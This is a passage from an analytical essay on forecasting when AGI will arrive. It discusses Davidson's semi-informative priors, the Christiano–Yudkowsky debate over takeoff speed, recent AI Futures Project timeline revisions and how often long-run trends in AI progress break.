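| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000 because that is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. The starting date matters more in the lower rows because they include more failed trials from before 2000, which a later start removes. The central estimate for compute also gives half its weight to a recent starting date.

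Davidson combined the rows, giving 30% of the weight to each and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest chance of existing already. Under the formula, the chance of n failures in a row is (m − 1)/(m + n − 1). For seventy years, that is 41% if the first year had a 1/50 chance and 93% if it had a 1/1,000 chance. Someone who started with equal weight on these two versions should now give the 1/50 version 31%. Davidson's overall answer was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. A forecaster who can't decide between starting dates can combine them the same way.

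Computing has grown much faster than his cautious scenario assumed. In that scenario, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million and use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3. By mid-2026, Grok 4 had already used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. Measured by compute, the field completed nearly all of the trials he had expected over 16 years in less than six, without reaching AGI. Those failures lower the chance that each further trial will succeed, but many more trials will now happen before 2036.

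The model's main weakness is that it ignores how good AI has become. It treats XCON and Claude Fable 5.2 alike, because neither is AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his figures for the next few years too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It probably makes them too low now. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the model, objected that there is no clear "first trial" for AGI and that the approach is useless. This goes too far, because Davidson doesn't claim that research works like repeated draws from a hat, and he found that a model in which AGI needs several steps in sequence gives, after about fifty years, yearly chances within a factor of two of his own. The simple model is a reasonable place to start, but forecasters should also use what they know about current AI.

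### Was deep learning a gentle bend or a warning?

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, sees the arrival of deep learning as an occasional bend in otherwise smooth progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it shows that abrupt change is normal and that more is coming. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who expected AI to develop gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had.

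Christiano argues that when only a few people are working on a technology, one clever idea can produce a big jump, but once the technology is valuable, thousands of people look for improvements and find them a little at a time. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described AlexNet as a prototype that changed people's views very quickly, and the deep learning of 2021 as an industry that was growing more predictably. He expected fewer surprises as it grew.

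He accepted that Go had been a real jump. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero) was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, his best guess was about ten years, right at AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump. But hardly anyone had been investing in Go programs before DeepMind, so he thought a jump there was weak evidence about a large industry.

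Yudkowsky's first reply was that people who like smooth graphs can always find one afterwards. He suspected, for instance, that measuring Go programs in handicap stones hid the size of AlphaGo's leap. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That answers the objection for Go, but not in general. Defensible choices put AlexNet from 2.5 to 17 years ahead of trend, so people can still choose a measure that suits their view.

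Yudkowsky's better argument is that gradual causes can have sudden effects. In a discussion with Christiano about one of Christiano's essays, he pointed out that AlphaGo used very little new technique compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. Chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery of a human brain, but they haven't traveled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so but was still useless. So a forecaster can be right that every AI system will be only slightly better than the last, and still be surprised by what one of them does.

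Christiano's best response was to ask for predictions. Batteries, solar panels, microscopes and computer chips have mostly unremarkable years, and anyone who thinks abrupt change is normal has to explain why it is so rare. He challenged Yudkowsky to name a technology other than nuclear weapons that had made the kind of leap Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and that money and people came into the field as they improved. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that was already spending more on weapons than almost any other.

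The two men disagreed less than their examples suggest. Christiano defined a slow transition as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought there was about a 30% chance of a faster one.

Events since 2021 partly support both of them. Reasoning models put Epoch AI's index only about nine months ahead of its old trend, the kind of small jump Christiano expects from a large industry. But the index also began rising about twice as fast when investors were already putting many billions of dollars into AI, so a large industry evidently doesn't guarantee that progress will continue at last year's rate.

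The mathematics results of 2026 are Yudkowsky's best evidence, because a forecaster could have extrapolated AI's benchmark scores correctly and still failed to predict those results. Christiano's view is the better guide to how capable the next model will be, but Yudkowsky's is a good reason not to assume that the model's effects will grow at the same pace as its capabilities.

### What current forecasts extrapolate

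The AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland and colleagues belong, has come to rely on increasingly recent evidence. Its original model extrapolated METR's time horizons, which go back to 2019, to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, added forecasting methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work, and moved the dates slightly earlier.

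The November update made a much bigger change. Its authors now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Davidson's method, with a first-year chance of 1/100 and a count starting in 1956, gives about 0.6% for the next year. The two forecasts differ so much because Davidson's leaves out what AI can already do.

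The main evidence for the change was METR's estimate, based on one year of data from one company, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. A record that short would normally be a poor basis for such a large revision. But if AI's help with research caused the speed-up, records from before 2025 would leave out the most important influence on the next few years. If the speed-up came mostly from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, the dates in the November forecasts are probably too early.

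Forecast dates depend heavily on the reference period. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, just over five doublings away. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured from data going back to 2019, models would reach a one-month time horizon in November 2028. At the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024, they would reach it in February 2027.

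Other people expect the present trend to end. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, said in 2025 that the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had already plateaued. He was referring to one way of improving models, and overall progress continued because developers had by then found another, reinforcement learning. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* forecasts an S-curve by assuming that there will be no new breakthrough, which is a strong assumption in a field that has had several. The point where an S-curve will flatten is also hard to predict until the flattening has begun, because the early part of the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

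The sceptics' strongest argument is that spending can't keep growing at its recent pace. The cost of training a leading model has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $1.8 trillion in six years, nearly twice what the whole industry currently spends in a year on data centres and other long-lasting assets. Budgets will have to grow more slowly well before then. Progress could keep its pace only if better methods, perhaps found by AI, made up the difference.

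### One break is evidence for both sides

Deep learning's break from the old trend in 2012 shows that a trend that has lasted for decades can stop being a good guide. People often cite this break as evidence that AI is likely to speed up again, but it is also a reason to doubt that today's fast rate will last.

AI's history has plenty of slowdowns too. Progress in speech recognition, Go programs and protein prediction stalled or slowed for years, which is easy to forget because new methods later sped it up again.

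The long record is therefore more useful for estimating how often trends break than for estimating how fast AI will improve. If the field as a whole has had three major breaks since 1956 (the bust of the late 1980s, the faster growth of computing from about 2010 and the speed-up of 2024), the chance of a break is about 4% a year. At that rate, there is a 92% chance of no break in the next two years, but only a 66% chance of none in the next ten. The list is short and debatable, and breaks may become more common if AI takes over more of the research. But even at 10% a year, the current trend would have an 81% chance of lasting two years and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

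Past breaks have both sped up and slowed down progress, so forecasters have to judge which kind is more likely from causes, such as limits on spending or AI's growing part in research. Even a forecaster who thinks the two equally likely should extend the range of dates further on the late side than on the early side. Suppose a milestone is 70 points away on some scale and AI gains 14 points a year, so the milestone should arrive in five years. If the pace doubles halfway through, the milestone arrives 15 months early, but if the pace halves, it arrives two and a half years late, and if progress stops, it never arrives.
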